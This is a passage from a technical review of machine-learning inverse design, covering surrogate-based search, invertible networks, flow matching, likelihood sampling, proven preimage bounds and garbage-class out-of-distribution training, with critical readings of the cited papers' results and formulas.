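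If the surrogate is wrong about T and R by the same amount, the two errors cancel in the formula and the score does not change. A prediction can therefore satisfy the law and still describe the wrong surface. Ensembles fail differently, by missing errors that all members share, so combining the two estimates might catch more errors than using either alone.

Xue and colleagues searched with a particle swarm, a population of candidate designs that move towards the best ones found so far. They tried two targets, a surface that blocks a band of frequencies and one that passes a band, and ran each method 100 times. A run succeeded if its best design had an average error below 0.1 when checked in the simulator.

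| Search method | Success, blocking | Success, passing | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, swarm shares one best design | 10% | 0% | 35 |
| Surrogate, each candidate follows its own best | 28% | 99% | 36 |
| Ensemble disagreement alone | 24% | 99% | 390 |
| Physics violation alone | 23% | 96% | 108 |
| Ensemble disagreement with simulator checks | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Physics violation with simulator checks | 45% | 100% | 158 |
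| Simulator for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 |

The shared best design causes severe failures by drawing the whole swarm to a single false match. Most of these runs ended with an error below 0.05 as predicted by the surrogate. Removing the shared best design, without using any uncertainty estimate, brought most of the improvement on the easier target.

Using uncertainty alone did not improve success rates over the plain surrogate. Xue and colleagues describe using it to draw candidates towards uncertain designs, the reverse of what Autoinverse does, because blocking surfaces are rare in the training data and a good one probably lies outside it. Their printed algorithms contradict this description by selecting the least uncertain design.

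Sending one design per iteration to the simulator improved the results. Later in each run, the search moves candidates towards designs that the simulator has confirmed as good, and switches to exploring uncertain ones after two iterations without progress. The success rate on the harder target rose to 45% with the physics score and 52% with the ensemble, a difference that is not statistically significant. According to the abstract, physics-informed uncertainty raised the rate to "over 50%", but in the results only the ensemble version exceeds 50%. A run with the physics score takes about a third as long as one with the ensemble and a ninth as long as simulating every candidate.

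Much of the gain may come from the simulator checks. In the later iterations, the design with the best predicted performance goes to the simulator, and the uncertainty score only influences where the candidates move. Xue and colleagues report no run with the same 30 simulator checks but no uncertainty score, so their experiments cannot separate the two contributions.

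## Can a method describe all the matching inputs, and refuse impossible requests?

Penalising uncertainty makes an inverted input more trustworthy. But the search still returns one input at a time, so the engineer doesn't learn which other inputs would have worked or how different they are.

A robot arm has a fixed shoulder and two links, each one metre long. To put the hand r metres from the shoulder, the elbow angle θ (zero when the arm is straight) must satisfy cos θ = (r² − 2)/2. At r = 1 the right-hand side is −0.5, so the elbow can bend by 120° in either direction. At r = 2 only the straight arm works. At r = 3 the formula requires a cosine of 3.5, which no angle has. A search for r = 1 returns only one of the two poses. A search for r = 3 also returns a pose, and the engineer can tell that the request was impossible only if the surrogate correctly predicts that the arm falls short.

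In their survey of inverse problems in physics, *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) write that a problem may have no solution because the observations are noisy or the forward model is inaccurate. In design, a problem may also have no solution simply because someone asked for something that physics doesn't allow.

One way to describe the whole preimage is to learn a probability distribution over inputs and draw many samples from it. Another is to compute a region of inputs and prove either that it contains every match or that it contains only matches.

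### Networks that run in both directions

A design usually has more parameters (P) than performance labels (L), the measured properties that a customer specifies. When it does, any function from labels back to parameters loses some of the possible designs. In 2019, Ardizzone and co-authors addressed this by adding a latent variable z, a list of P − L random numbers, so that the labels and z together contain as many numbers as the design has parameters. An invertible network then maps each design x to a pair (y, z), where y is the labels, and can map that pair exactly back to x. To get designs for a request y*, the engineer draws several values of z and runs the network backwards on each pair (y*, z). In the two-link arm, z would determine which way the elbow bends.

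The network is invertible because of how its layers work. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and computes

v₁ = u₁ · exp(s₂(u₂)) + t₂(u₂),
v₂ = u₂ · exp(s₁(v₁)) + t₁(v₁),

where s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are ordinary small networks. To undo the layer, start from v₁ and v₂. Since v₁ is available, so are s₁(v₁) and t₁(v₁), and u₂ = (v₂ − t₁(v₁)) / exp(s₁(v₁)). With u₂ recovered, the first line gives u₁ in the same way. Nobody ever has to invert the small networks themselves, so they can be as complicated as necessary.

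Training minimises three terms. The first is the error in the predicted labels. The second is the difference between the values of z that the network produces and draws from a standard normal distribution, and the third is the difference between generated designs and real ones. Both differences are calculated using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two collections of samples differ. The second term lets the engineer draw z from a normal distribution after training and still get realistic designs.

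Running every possible z backwards gives exactly the network's own preimage of y*. The network's forward prediction for each of these designs is therefore y*, so the prediction cannot be used to identify a bad design.

A one-to-one map cannot reveal an impossible request either. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (de Campos, Drygala and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a map returns a design for every request, including an aircraft wing profile with negative drag. The returned parameters may also lie outside the permitted range, so the paper proposes generating many designs and discarding the invalid ones. It recommends displaying the share of valid designs as a warning, because if almost none are valid, the engineer's limits on the design probably conflict with the requested performance. This share takes very little computation, but it won't detect a request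 that leads to ordinary-looking designs with the wrong performance.

### Diagonal Flow Matching

A newer invertible method keeps some evidence of failure in its output. It builds on flow matching, in which a network learns to move points along straight lines. Each training example supplies a starting point s₀ and an end point s₁. At time t, between 0 and 1, the moving point is at (1 − t)s₀ + t·s₁, and its velocity is s₁ − s₀. The network receives t and the current position and learns by least squares to predict the velocity. Once trained, it moves a new point in many small steps along the predicted velocities. Taking the steps in reverse leads back towards the start.

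The obvious way to apply this to design is to start from the noise and labels, [z; y], and end at the design x. Both lists have P entries, so each label shares a coordinate with a design parameter, and the network learns the difference between the two. In a gas turbine combustor, that might mean subtracting a pressure loss from a length. The pairing depends on the arbitrary order in which the parameters are listed. When de Campos and colleagues tried four orders on a combustor with six parameters and three labels, the error of the generated designs varied by a factor of more than six.

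Diagonal Flow Matching avoids the mixed pairs by using P + L coordinates. It starts at [z; y], where z now has P random numbers, and ends at [x; 0]. The design coordinates start as noise and become a design, while the label coordinates start as the request and shrink to zero. The model learns the velocity [x − z; −y]. With this method, the order of the parameters made almost no difference, and the error was lower than in any of the four earlier runs.

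In an example with one parameter and one label, a training design has x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, and the noise is z = 0.2. The point travels from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.7, 0), so its velocity is (0.5, −0.6) and it passes (0.45, 0.3) halfway. After training, the engineer requests y* = 0.6. The steps start from different noise and end at (0.68, 0.03), so the generated design is 0.68. The label coordinate should have reached zero but ended at 0.03.

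The method has two uncertainty scores. The first, Zero-Deviation, is the squared size of this leftover, here 0.0009, and needs no extra computation. The second, Self-Consistency, replaces the leftover with zero and runs the network backwards from (0.68, 0). If this gives a label of 0.55, the score is (0.55 − 0.6)² = 0.0025. The leftover must be replaced because running backwards from (0.68, 0.03) would return to the start and give a score of about zero for any request.

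Zero-Deviation measures a request's similarity to the training data more than its feasibility. During training, the label coordinates at time t equal (1 − t)y and their velocity is −y, so the correct velocity is always the current value divided by −(1 − t), whatever the design. A network that learned this rule perfectly and applied it everywhere would bring every request to zero, possible or not. The score works because real networks follow the rule closely for requests like those in the training data and less closely elsewhere. In principle, a better network could therefore make the score less useful. Self-Consistency doesn't have this weakness, because the backward run has to recover the request from the design alone.

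Taking steps that are too large could also have caused the leftover. De Campos and colleagues ruled this out on the combustor by trying nine step schemes. The score detected unfamiliar requests almost equally well with all of them.

### Accuracy and coverage

On all five benchmarks, Diagonal Flow Matching came closer to the requested labels than an invertible network of similar size. Its mean squared error was 13 times lower on the combustor, 2.3 times lower on airfoils (the cross-sections of wings), and only 1.4 times lower on an optical coating with 128 layers.

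Samples can be accurate without covering the whole preimage. De Campos and colleagues measure diversity by the variance of the designs generated for one request. The older invertible network often scores higher on this measure, but part of its variety comes from designs that miss the target. When only accurate designs are counted, Diagonal Flow Matching still produces varied designs in cases where the older network has few or none left.

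Variance is still a weak test of coverage, as one of their benchmarks, DTLZ2, shows. This test function has three outputs whose squares add up to (1 + g)², where g is the sum of (xᵢ − 0.5)² over all but the first two parameters. Apart from special cases, a request fixes g and the first two parameters. The rest can lie anywhere on a sphere of radius √g, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. A generator that returned just two opposite points of this sphere, equally often, would have the same variance as one that covered it evenly. Because the true preimage has such a simple shape, researchers could measure coverage directly, which would be more informative.

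### Testing the scores

De Campos and colleagues tested the uncertainty scores in three ways on the combustor, the airfoils and DTLZ2 with 12 to 100 parameters. First, they generated ten designs for each request, kept the one with the lowest score and compared its error with that of a random choice. Second, they generated one design for each of 1,000 requests and rejected the 20% with the highest scores. Third, they mixed ordinary requests with others just outside the training data and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. They compared their two scores with the disagreement among five Diagonal Flow Matching networks when all five predict the labels of a design that one of them generated.

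| Benchmark | Error cut, best of 10: Zero-Deviation | Same: ensemble | Error cut, rejecting 20%: Zero-Deviation | Same: ensemble | AUROC: Zero-Deviation | AUROC: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustor | 23% | −17% | 27% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Airfoils | 31% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DTLZ2, 12 parameters | 13% | −4% | 20% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DTLZ2, 24 parameters | 7% | 3% | 8% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
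| DTLZ2, 50 parameters | 16% | −3% | 17% | −1% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DTLZ2, 100 parameters | 28% | −5% | 10% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Zero-Deviation helped in every test. Self-Consistency was about as good at choosing designs (gains of 5% to 31%) and rejecting them (9% to 24%), but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar requests, with an AUROC of only 0.51 on DTLZ2 with 100 parameters.

These gains are useful but well short of what perfect knowledge would allow. Always choosing the best of the ten designs would have cut the error by 81% to 94%, and rejecting the worst fifth would have cut it by 34% to 57%.

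The table supports only some of what de Campos and colleagues conclude about ensembles. Ensemble disagreement was worse than a random choice in four of the six best-of-ten tests, but it was the best score at rejecting designs for airfoils and for DTLZ2 with 24 parameters. They also call it consistently the weakest at detection, but another baseline, the flow matching loss at the halfway point, was weaker on DTLZ2 with 12, 24 and 50 parameters.

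### Unfamiliar and impossible requests

The detection test is deliberately hard, because its unfamiliar requests lie only 2% to 8% of the label range away from the nearest training example. When requests lie at least 15% away, Zero-Deviation's AUROC is at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

Being outside the training data doesn't make a request impossible, although De Campos and colleagues describe these requests as unfeasible. The DTLZ2 training designs have values of g up to 2, but even the 12-parameter version can reach 2.5. A request that needs g = 2.1 is therefore unfamiliar but attainable, and refusing it would mean rejecting a real design.

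Three additional airfoil tests come closer to testing whether a method can refuse impossible requests. The first uses requests for negative drag, and the second uses requests for an extreme lift-to-drag ratio of 200 to 500. The third combines lift and drag values that are individually normal but require less drag at that lift than any airfoil in the data seems to achieve. Zero-Deviation reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all three. Ensemble disagreement did slightly better on negative drag, with 0.999, but reached only 0.826 on the unusual combination. The third test matters most in practice, since a simple check on each label would catch negative drag.

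How far these results apply to real devices depends on what served as the true process. For DTLZ2, the optical coating and a benchmark based on image statistics, it was the exact formula, but of these three only DTLZ2 was part of the uncertainty tests. For the combustor and the airfoils, it was a learned surrogate, whose predictions determined whether each generated design had met the request. De Campos and colleagues checked that adding noise to these surrogates, or replacing the airfoil surrogate with nine others, did not change which generator was the most accurate. The checks don't cover the ranking of the uncertainty scores.

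The problem is more serious in the follow-up with Drygala. The group again used Zero-Deviation to choose the best of ten designs, first for airfoils and then for a rotating detonation combustor, an experimental device in which a detonation wave travels round a ring. For airfoils, the typical error fell by 2.5% for lift, 11.2% for drag and 7.6% for moment, the twisting force. For the combustor, which had only 166 measured training cases, it fell by 14.7% for wave speed and 31.2% for a second label, the harmonic dominance ratio.

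These figures are root-mean-square errors, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier squared errors. Even the best airfoil result, an 11.2% reduction, corresponds to a reduction of about 21% in squared error, less than the 31% in the first paper.

The neural networks used to evaluate the designs were also not very accurate. On held-out airfoil simulations, their error was 0.0132 for drag and 0.0451 for moment. The generated designs' errors, as estimated with these networks, were smaller, at 0.0106 and 0.0318. For the harmonic dominance ratio, the forward model predicted held-out measurements only slightly better than always guessing the average. A 31.2% improvement predicted by such a model is weak evidence about the real combustor, and the researchers state that they did not build and measure any of the generated designs.

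### Why ensembles can steer well and rank badly

Ensemble disagreement worked very well in Autoinverse and poorly here, but these results need not conflict, because it is used for different purposes. Autoinverse uses it to steer the search back towards the training data. In the best-of-ten test, one generator has already produced all the candidates for a given request, and most of them are probably in regions where the networks were trained. Disagreement may distinguish familiar from unfamiliar regions quite well and still contain little information about which of ten familiar designs is best. On the combustor, its correlation with the actual error was 0.07. It was much better at recognising requests for negative drag, where the designs come from outside the normal range.

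The comparison also leaves out the part of the Autoinverse objective that measures the gap to the target. The best-of-ten test uses only the ensemble's disagreement as its score, so a design scores excellently even if all five networks predict the same large gap. Self-Consistency directly measures a predicted gap. A fairer test would rank the candidates by the ensemble's predicted gap plus its disagreement, but the Diagonal Flow Matching paper doesn't include one.

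The ensembles also differ. Autoinverse benefited from varied activation functions, while the five networks here share a design and differ only in their random starts, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Sampling designs by their chance of success

A method can also find matching inputs without training an inverse model. Mu, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed *GUIDe* for responses that are whole curves, such as how much stress a material withstands as it stretches. It trains only a forward model with an uncertainty estimate, then samples designs according to how likely they are to meet the request.

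The user gives a target curve and a tolerance ε. For each design x, the forward model predicts a distribution over curves, and the likelihood is

L(x) = Pr(the response stays within ε of the target at every point | x).

This is easy to work out for a single number. Suppose the target is 100, the tolerance is 10, and the prediction follows a normal distribution.

| Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of landing between 90 and 110 |
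|---|---|---|
| 102 | 5 | 94% |
| 102 | 20 | 38% |
| 130 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 130 | 20 | 14% |

Uncertainty lowers the likelihood when the mean prediction is close to the target, much like the penalty in Autoinverse, but raises it when the prediction misses, because the true output might be closer to the target than the model predicts. GUIDe can therefore propose designs that a pure penalty would reject, which probably helps it find solutions outside the training data. For the same reason, a high uncertainty estimate does not by itself lead to a refusal.

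The chance of matching a whole curve depends on how the errors at its points are related. If a curve has 50 points and the response has an independent 95% chance of being within tolerance at each, the chance of success at all 50 is 8%. Real curves are smooth, so errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, and the true chance is higher. Mu and colleagues add this correlation to the predicted distribution and make it weaker for points that are farther apart.

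GUIDe first uses a particle swarm to find a design with a likelihood above zero. It then runs Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each design in proportion to its probability. At each step, the walk proposes a small random change to the current design. If all permitted designs were equally plausible beforehand, it accepts the change whenever the likelihood rises, and one time in three when the likelihood falls to a third of its previous value. After many steps, the visited designs are samples from the distribution of solutions.

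Mu and colleagues tested GUIDe on a composite inspired by nacre, the hard material inside some seashells. Ten parameters describe the soft layers between the composite's grains. They trained the forward model on 1,669 simulated designs and estimated its uncertainty by repeating predictions with random neurons switched off. They checked every result with a finite-element simulation independent of the forward model. Over 50 ordinary targets, 63.9% of GUIDe's designs met the tolerance, compared with 60.8% for a diffusion model that generates designs directly and 16% for a genetic algorithm that searched the forward model. GUIDe therefore has little advantage over the diffusion model for finding a single design for an ordinary target.

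The likelihood is the more useful result. When Mu and colleagues grouped designs by likelihood, the correlation between likelihood and the share of designs that worked was 0.95. The likelihood therefore puts designs in roughly the right order, and an engineer who checks the most likely designs first should need fewer simulations. But the correlation does not show that 90% of the designs with a likelihood of 0.9 will work, and Mu and colleagues report a success rate of a little over 70% for the high-likelihood region.

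GUIDe's advantage was larger on unusual targets. One was a material 50% stiffer than any in the training set, and another was a material half as stiff as the softest in the set. GUIDe found working designs for both, many with parameters well outside the training range. On a third target, a strong and brittle material, its success rate was similar to the diffusion model's, but its working designs were far more varied. On a measure that roughly counts the distinct designs in a collection, GUIDe scored 9.0 and both competitors scored 1.9.

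For a fourth target, with a long plateau before the material breaks, GUIDe proposed 2,000 designs instead of refusing the request. Mu and colleagues simulated 200 of these, and only 10% worked, compared with one in 200 for the diffusion model and none for the genetic algorithm. They had chosen the 200 for variety, so simulating the most likely designs first might have worked better.

Mu and colleagues demonstrate refusal on two targets, a parabola and random noise. GUIDe returned nothing for either, while the diffusion model produced designs that were clearly wrong. Both targets look nothing like a real stress curve, so they are easy cases. Mu and colleagues didn't test slightly impossible targets like the airfoil combinations, or count how often GUIDe refuses a request that has a solution. A refusal also depends on the forward model, the tolerance and whether the swarm finds a starting design,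 so it doesn't prove that no solution exists.

### How wide the distribution is

A distribution can also show which parts of an input the output barely constrains. *Accelerating Bayesian inverse design in computational fluid dynamics using neural operators* applies the same kind of sampling to a nozzle, a tube whose width changes along its length. The researchers compute a distribution over nozzle shapes from noisy values of the Mach number (the speed of the gas relative to the speed of sound) at 5 to 100 positions. In a faster version, they replace the flow simulation with a neural operator, a network that maps one whole curve to another, in this case the nozzle's width to the Mach number.

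The distribution was wide with few measurements and narrowed steadily with more. Even with measurements almost everywhere, the shape stayed uncertain downstream of the shock, a sudden change in the flow. The gas there moves more slowly than sound, and its speed hardly depends on small changes in width, so several shapes fit the data about equally well. More measurements of the same kind would narrow the range, but the speed would still be insensitive to width. A search that returned only one nozzle would not show this uncertainty.

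The width of the distribution also depends on choices unrelated to the physics, such as how the shape is described mathematically. The researchers described the same nozzle in three ways. A single polynomial gave wider uncertainty than a B-spline, which is a chain of short smooth curves, and about five times the error.

The neural operator closely reproduced the distribution from the full simulation. With 40 or more measurements, however, its average prediction of the flow was less accurate than the simulation's, because errors near the shock began to matter once the data left little other uncertainty. The calculation has no separate term for the operator's errors, so only the adjustable measurement noise can account for them. All these results are for one reference nozzle with synthetic measurements.

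### Regions with proven boundaries

Sampling cannot rule out a matching input that no sample hit. Methods from neural network verification can, by bounding the preimage (the set of all matching inputs) from inside and outside. An inner bound contains only inputs that give the requested output, and an outer bound contains all of them. Kotha and co-authors developed outer bounds in 2023, and a family of methods called PREMAP computes both kinds.

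They rely on linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. Suppose that a ReLU receives a value a, which lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output is never above the line u(a − l)/(u − l) and never below λa, for any λ from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines through the whole network gives two linear functions with

f_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_up(x)

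for every x in the chosen range. If the request is f(x) ≥ c, every x with f_low(x) ≥ c certainly satisfies it, and any x with f_up(x) < c certainly doesn't.

For example, the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the requested output is at least 0.5. The true preimage has two parts, from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 everywhere, so the outer bound is the entire range. For the lower bound, choosing λ = 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second gives f_low(x) = x, which proves that every x from 0.5 to 1 meets the request but misses the other part.

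Splitting the range at zero solves this. To the right of zero, the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off, so the relaxation is exact and gives 0.5 to 1. The left half gives −1 to −0.5. In larger networks, each split usually tightens the bounds without making them exact, and the algorithm keeps splitting where the inner and outer bounds differ most.

The same computation can prove that a request is impossible for the network, which no sampler can do. If someone requests an output of at least 1.2, the upper function of 1 rules it out immediately.

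The number of pieces can become too large to compute. Halving the range of every input once gives 16,384 boxes for the 14 airfoil parameters, which a computer can handle, but about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. Practical algorithms split only where it helps, or split on whether individual ReLUs are active, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case. Proven preimages therefore suit small controllers and surrogates with few inputs much better than image classifiers.

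### Listing every solution

For binarised networks, a SAT solver can in principle list the preimage exactly. Consider one neuron that switches on when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are on. Requiring it to be on is the same as requiring

(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c).

The solver might first return a and b on with c off. Adding the condition (not a) or (not b) or c excludes this solution, so the next run returns a different one. With each new solution excluded in the same way, the second, third and fourth runs return the other three solutions. The fifth run finds that no assignment satisfies all the conditions, which proves that the list of four is complete. If the first run finds this, the network cannot produce the requested output. The same method works for a whole network, with extra variables for the outputs of its hidden neurons.

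The list becomes far too long for images. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, about 10²³⁶. If a classifier assigns each of them to one of ten classes, one class must contain at least 10²³⁵ images. So a solver can produce examples, or prove that none exist under some additional condition, but it cannot list the whole preimage. Additional conditions make the task manageable. For example, a solver could list all the images that differ from a given digit in at most two pixels and receive another label, because only 307,720 other images are that close to the digit.

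### A proof about the network only

Relaxation and SAT solving both prove properties of the network, not of the process it approximates. In the earlier example, where 100 of a surrogate's 110 matching inputs were false, a perfect preimage algorithm would return all 110 and correctly certify that each one matches. Likewise, an airfoil surrogate may predict negative drag somewhere in its input range. A request for negative drag would then have a non-empty proven preimage, even though no such airfoil can exist.

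A proof of impossibility has the same restriction. Even if a surrogate never outputs more than 1.2 kilonewtons of lift, the real wing might produce more in a region where the surrogate has no data.

One could narrow the gap by applying the bounds to an ensemble and keeping only the inputs for which every member gives the requested output. This would provably remove every false match on which the members disagree, but it would leave the mistakes they share. To guarantee anything about the process itself, a method needs new data from that process, which conformal methods use.

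## How can inverted inputs teach a classifier to reject unfamiliar ones?

The meaningless images that inversion finds can also be used to train the classifier. They are labeled as examples of a garbage class, which is an extra output alongside the n real classes, so that the classifier learns to reject such images.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search to produce patterned images that a trained classifier labelled with high confidence. They added these images to the training set as class n + 1, trained a new classifier and ran the search again. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, the search still found unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence after retraining. Repeating the process 15 times made no difference,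 although fooling images by then made up a quarter of the training set.

Even the ImageNet result may be narrower than it looks. The retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. These pictures came from a website whose images have the same mathematical form as the evolved ones, so the classifier had learned to spot a style of image rather than unfamiliar images in general.

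### Why add a class?

The alternative is to keep the n classes and train the classifier to give them all equal probability on unwanted images, as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that an extra class is better when the unwanted training examples all lie close to the real data.

Vernekar and colleagues start from Hein and colleagues' theorem about extreme confidence far from the data. Even if a classifier gives the real classes equal probabilities near the data, it still assigns near certainty to one of them further out. Adding a garbage class means the classifier can assign that near certainty to the garbage class instead, and so reject the input. Vernekar and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee training will produce such a solution.

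One test used two clusters of points in a plane, with unwanted training points placed close around each cluster. The classifier trained to give unwanted points equal probabilities for every class was highly confident about many points far from both clusters, while the one with a garbage class rejected them. When the unwanted training points covered the whole test area, both classifiers worked.

The garbage class therefore depends on examples that surround the data. Vernekar and colleagues tried to produce them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. Even in two dimensions, and after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the boundary. Covering the boundary of a set of 784-pixel images should be much harder. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*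 (2019) describes an attempt to cover it more fully by generating two categories of sample.

Examples that are too much like the data cause the opposite problem. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, analysed classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with generated images as an extra class. Suppose that real images have density p at some point, generated images have density g there, and the training set contains equal numbers of both. The ideal classifier then gives the extra class a probability of

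g / (p + g).

(The paper prints p on top, which must be a slip, because the text draws the opposite conclusion.) This classifier rejects real images wherever generated images are denser than real ones. Dai and colleagues also prove that a generator that copies the real distribution perfectly need not improve classification. They recommend a "complement" generator, which fills the space between the classes but not the classes themselves. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) calls this requirement too strong and argues that an imperfect generator can be enough.

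### The algorithm, line by line

In 2024, Suhail and colleagues described a version of the garbage class that they first filled with Gaussian noise. They trained the classifier for one epoch (a pass through the training data), inverted it, and added the inverted images to the garbage class before the next epoch. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Suhail, Shaik and Sethi, 2025) added an uncertainty score for use at test time but still put every inverted image into the garbage class. *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, December 2025), short for Training–Inversion–Exclusion, also used the score during training, adding only the inverted images with high uncertainty to the garbage class. None of these versions needs a collection of real unfamiliar images, which is their main practical advantage.

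TIE begins by filling the garbage class with noise. It then repeats these steps for 20 epochs:

1. Compute a weight for each class from its share of the training set. The garbage class keeps growing, and the weights are meant to correct the imbalance. (The algorithm lists the weights simply as proportions, but to correct an imbalance they would have to be larger for smaller classes.)
2. Train the classifier on the real images and the garbage, multiplying the loss on each image by the weight of its class.
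3. Train the generator to invert the classifier in its current state. This covers all n + 1 classes, including the garbage class.
4. Collect generated images for every class.
5. Calculate the uncertainty score UE for every real training image. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these scores and set the threshold τ = μ + λσ, with λ = 0.5.
6. Move each generated image whose UE is above τ into the garbage class. The others play no further part.
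7. Update the class weights.

The classifier's learning rate is a tenth of the generator's, which gives the generator time to adapt to each change in the classifier. The paper's settings add about 1,000 images per class to the garbage class in each epoch. The paper also reports that the classifier becomes more certain about the generated images over time, so it's unclear how that number stays steady.

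At test time, the classifier rejects an image if the garbage class has the highest probability. Otherwise it calculates UE and rejects the image if the score is above the final τ. An image that passes both checks gets the label of the most probable class.

Suppose that late in training 95% of the training images have a UE of 0.01 and the other 5% have a UE of 0.40. The mean is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.085 and τ is about 0.07. As the classifier becomes more confident about real images, τ falls and the rule becomes stricter. If test images behave like training images, the threshold in this example rejects one familiar image in 20. The same λ would reject about 31% of them if the scores followed a normal distribution, so λ = 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms.

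### How the generator receives its instructions

As in the earlier inversion papers, the generator receives random numbers and a conditioning vector of class probabilities. The algorithm makes this vector by drawing one number per class from a standard normal distribution and applying softmax. With three classes, for example, draws of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The largest entry determines the class, so this vector specifies class 1, but with only 63% confidence.

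In what Suhail and colleagues call soft conditioning, the generator receives a vector that encodes the class instead of the label, and many different vectors can encode the same class. Suhail and Sethi (2025) say in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* that ordinary label conditioning was ineffective for inversion, and that using vectors makes the generator less likely to take easy shortcuts.

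The generator's loss in TIE has three parts:

α · KL + β · CE + γ · cosine,

with α = 0.1, β = 1, and γ starting at 10 and rising to as much as 100. KL is the divergence between the conditioning vector and the classifier's output for the generated image. CE is the cross-entropy, which in the earlier papers is −log q for the requested class, where q is the probability that the classifier gives it. The cosine term concerns the variety of the images.

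KL and CE ask for different things. KL is lowest when the classifier's output equals the soft vector, and CE is lowest when the classifier is completely certain. Leaving the cosine term aside, one can work out exactly where they balance. Write ỹ for the soft vector and e for the vector with 1 at the requested class and 0 elsewhere. Apart from a constant, the two terms add up to −Σ(αỹᵢ + βeᵢ) log qᵢ, which is lowest when

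q = (αỹ + βe) / (α + β).

With TIE's weights, the target is therefore about 91% certainty in the requested class and 9% soft vector. For a digit classifier with a garbage class, the soft vector has 11 entries, the largest typically around 0.3. If the other ten are 0.07 each, the ideal output gives the requested class a probability of (0.03 + 1)/1.1, or 94%. The loss therefore mostly favors images that the classifier labels confidently, even though the conditioning vector is soft.

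The cosine term compares the features of the images in a batch, where an image's features are the numbers it produces in one of the classifier's last layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two earlier generator papers, the term is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images, so minimising it makes the images more varied. The 2024 paper adds an orthogonality penalty for the same purpose, but TIE drops this penalty.

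TIE instead gives the term as the average of 1 − cosine similarity. Two nearly identical images with a similarity of 0.9 then add 0.1 to the loss, while two at right angles add 1. Minimising this would make the images more alike, but TIE says that the term encourages diversity and that raising γ widens the exploration of the input space. This is probably a misprint of the earlier formula. If the code has the same error, the generator would tend to produce similar images, and with γ at 100 this term would dominate the loss. The garbage class would then cover much less than intended.

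### What the uncertainty score measures

For a classifier with K = n + 1 outputs, UE compares the output p with the uniform distribution, which gives 1/K to every class:

UE = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − 1/K)² / Σ(δᵢₖ − 1/K)².

Here k is the most probable class, and δᵢₖ is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the squared distance of p from the uniform distribution, divided by its largest possible value.

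The formula looks more complicated than it is. Multiplying out the numerator gives Σpᵢ² − (2/K)Σpᵢ + K/K². Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is Σpᵢ² − 1/K. The denominator is the same expression for an output that is completely certain, so it equals 1 − 1/K whichever class k is. Substituting both gives

UE = (1 − Σpᵢ²) / (1 − 1/K).

The numerator is the Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random from p would differ. Dividing by 1 − 1/K rescales it to run from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a uniform output.

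For ten digits and a garbage class, K = 11 and the division amounts to multiplying by 1.1.

| Output of the classifier | Σp² | UE |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 0.999, the rest at 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| One class at 0.9, the rest at 0.01 | 0.811 | 0.21 |
| Two classes at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| All classes at 1/11 | 0.091 | 1 |

When the classifier is confident, UE contains almost no information beyond softmax confidence. If the top class has probability 0.9, UE is between 0.198 and 0.208 no matter how the remaining 0.1 is divided among the other classes. The division matters more at lower confidence, and UE can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80 when the top class has probability 0.5.

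UE therefore restates the softmax output of a single network and does not measure epistemic uncertainty separately. Consider a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and a photograph of a shoe that resembles both about equally. If the classifier gives 0.5 to each digit in both cases, UE is 0.55 for both images, even though the uncertainty comes from real ambiguity in the smudge and from a lack of relevant data for the shoe. An ensemble might distinguish them, because its members could all give 0.5 to each digit for the smudge, while for the shoe some predict 4 and others 9. If the single network instead gives the shoe 0.999 for one digit, UE is 0.002, as it would be for a clear digit.

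Suhail and colleagues argue in TIE's introduction that uncertainty estimates added after training often miss epistemic uncertainty, because they come from a fixed model and do not revisit how its decision boundaries formed. TIE does revisit them. Its training on garbage images may well make the softmax output more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, which would improve UE. That improvement would come from the training, since UE has no information beyond the softmax output.

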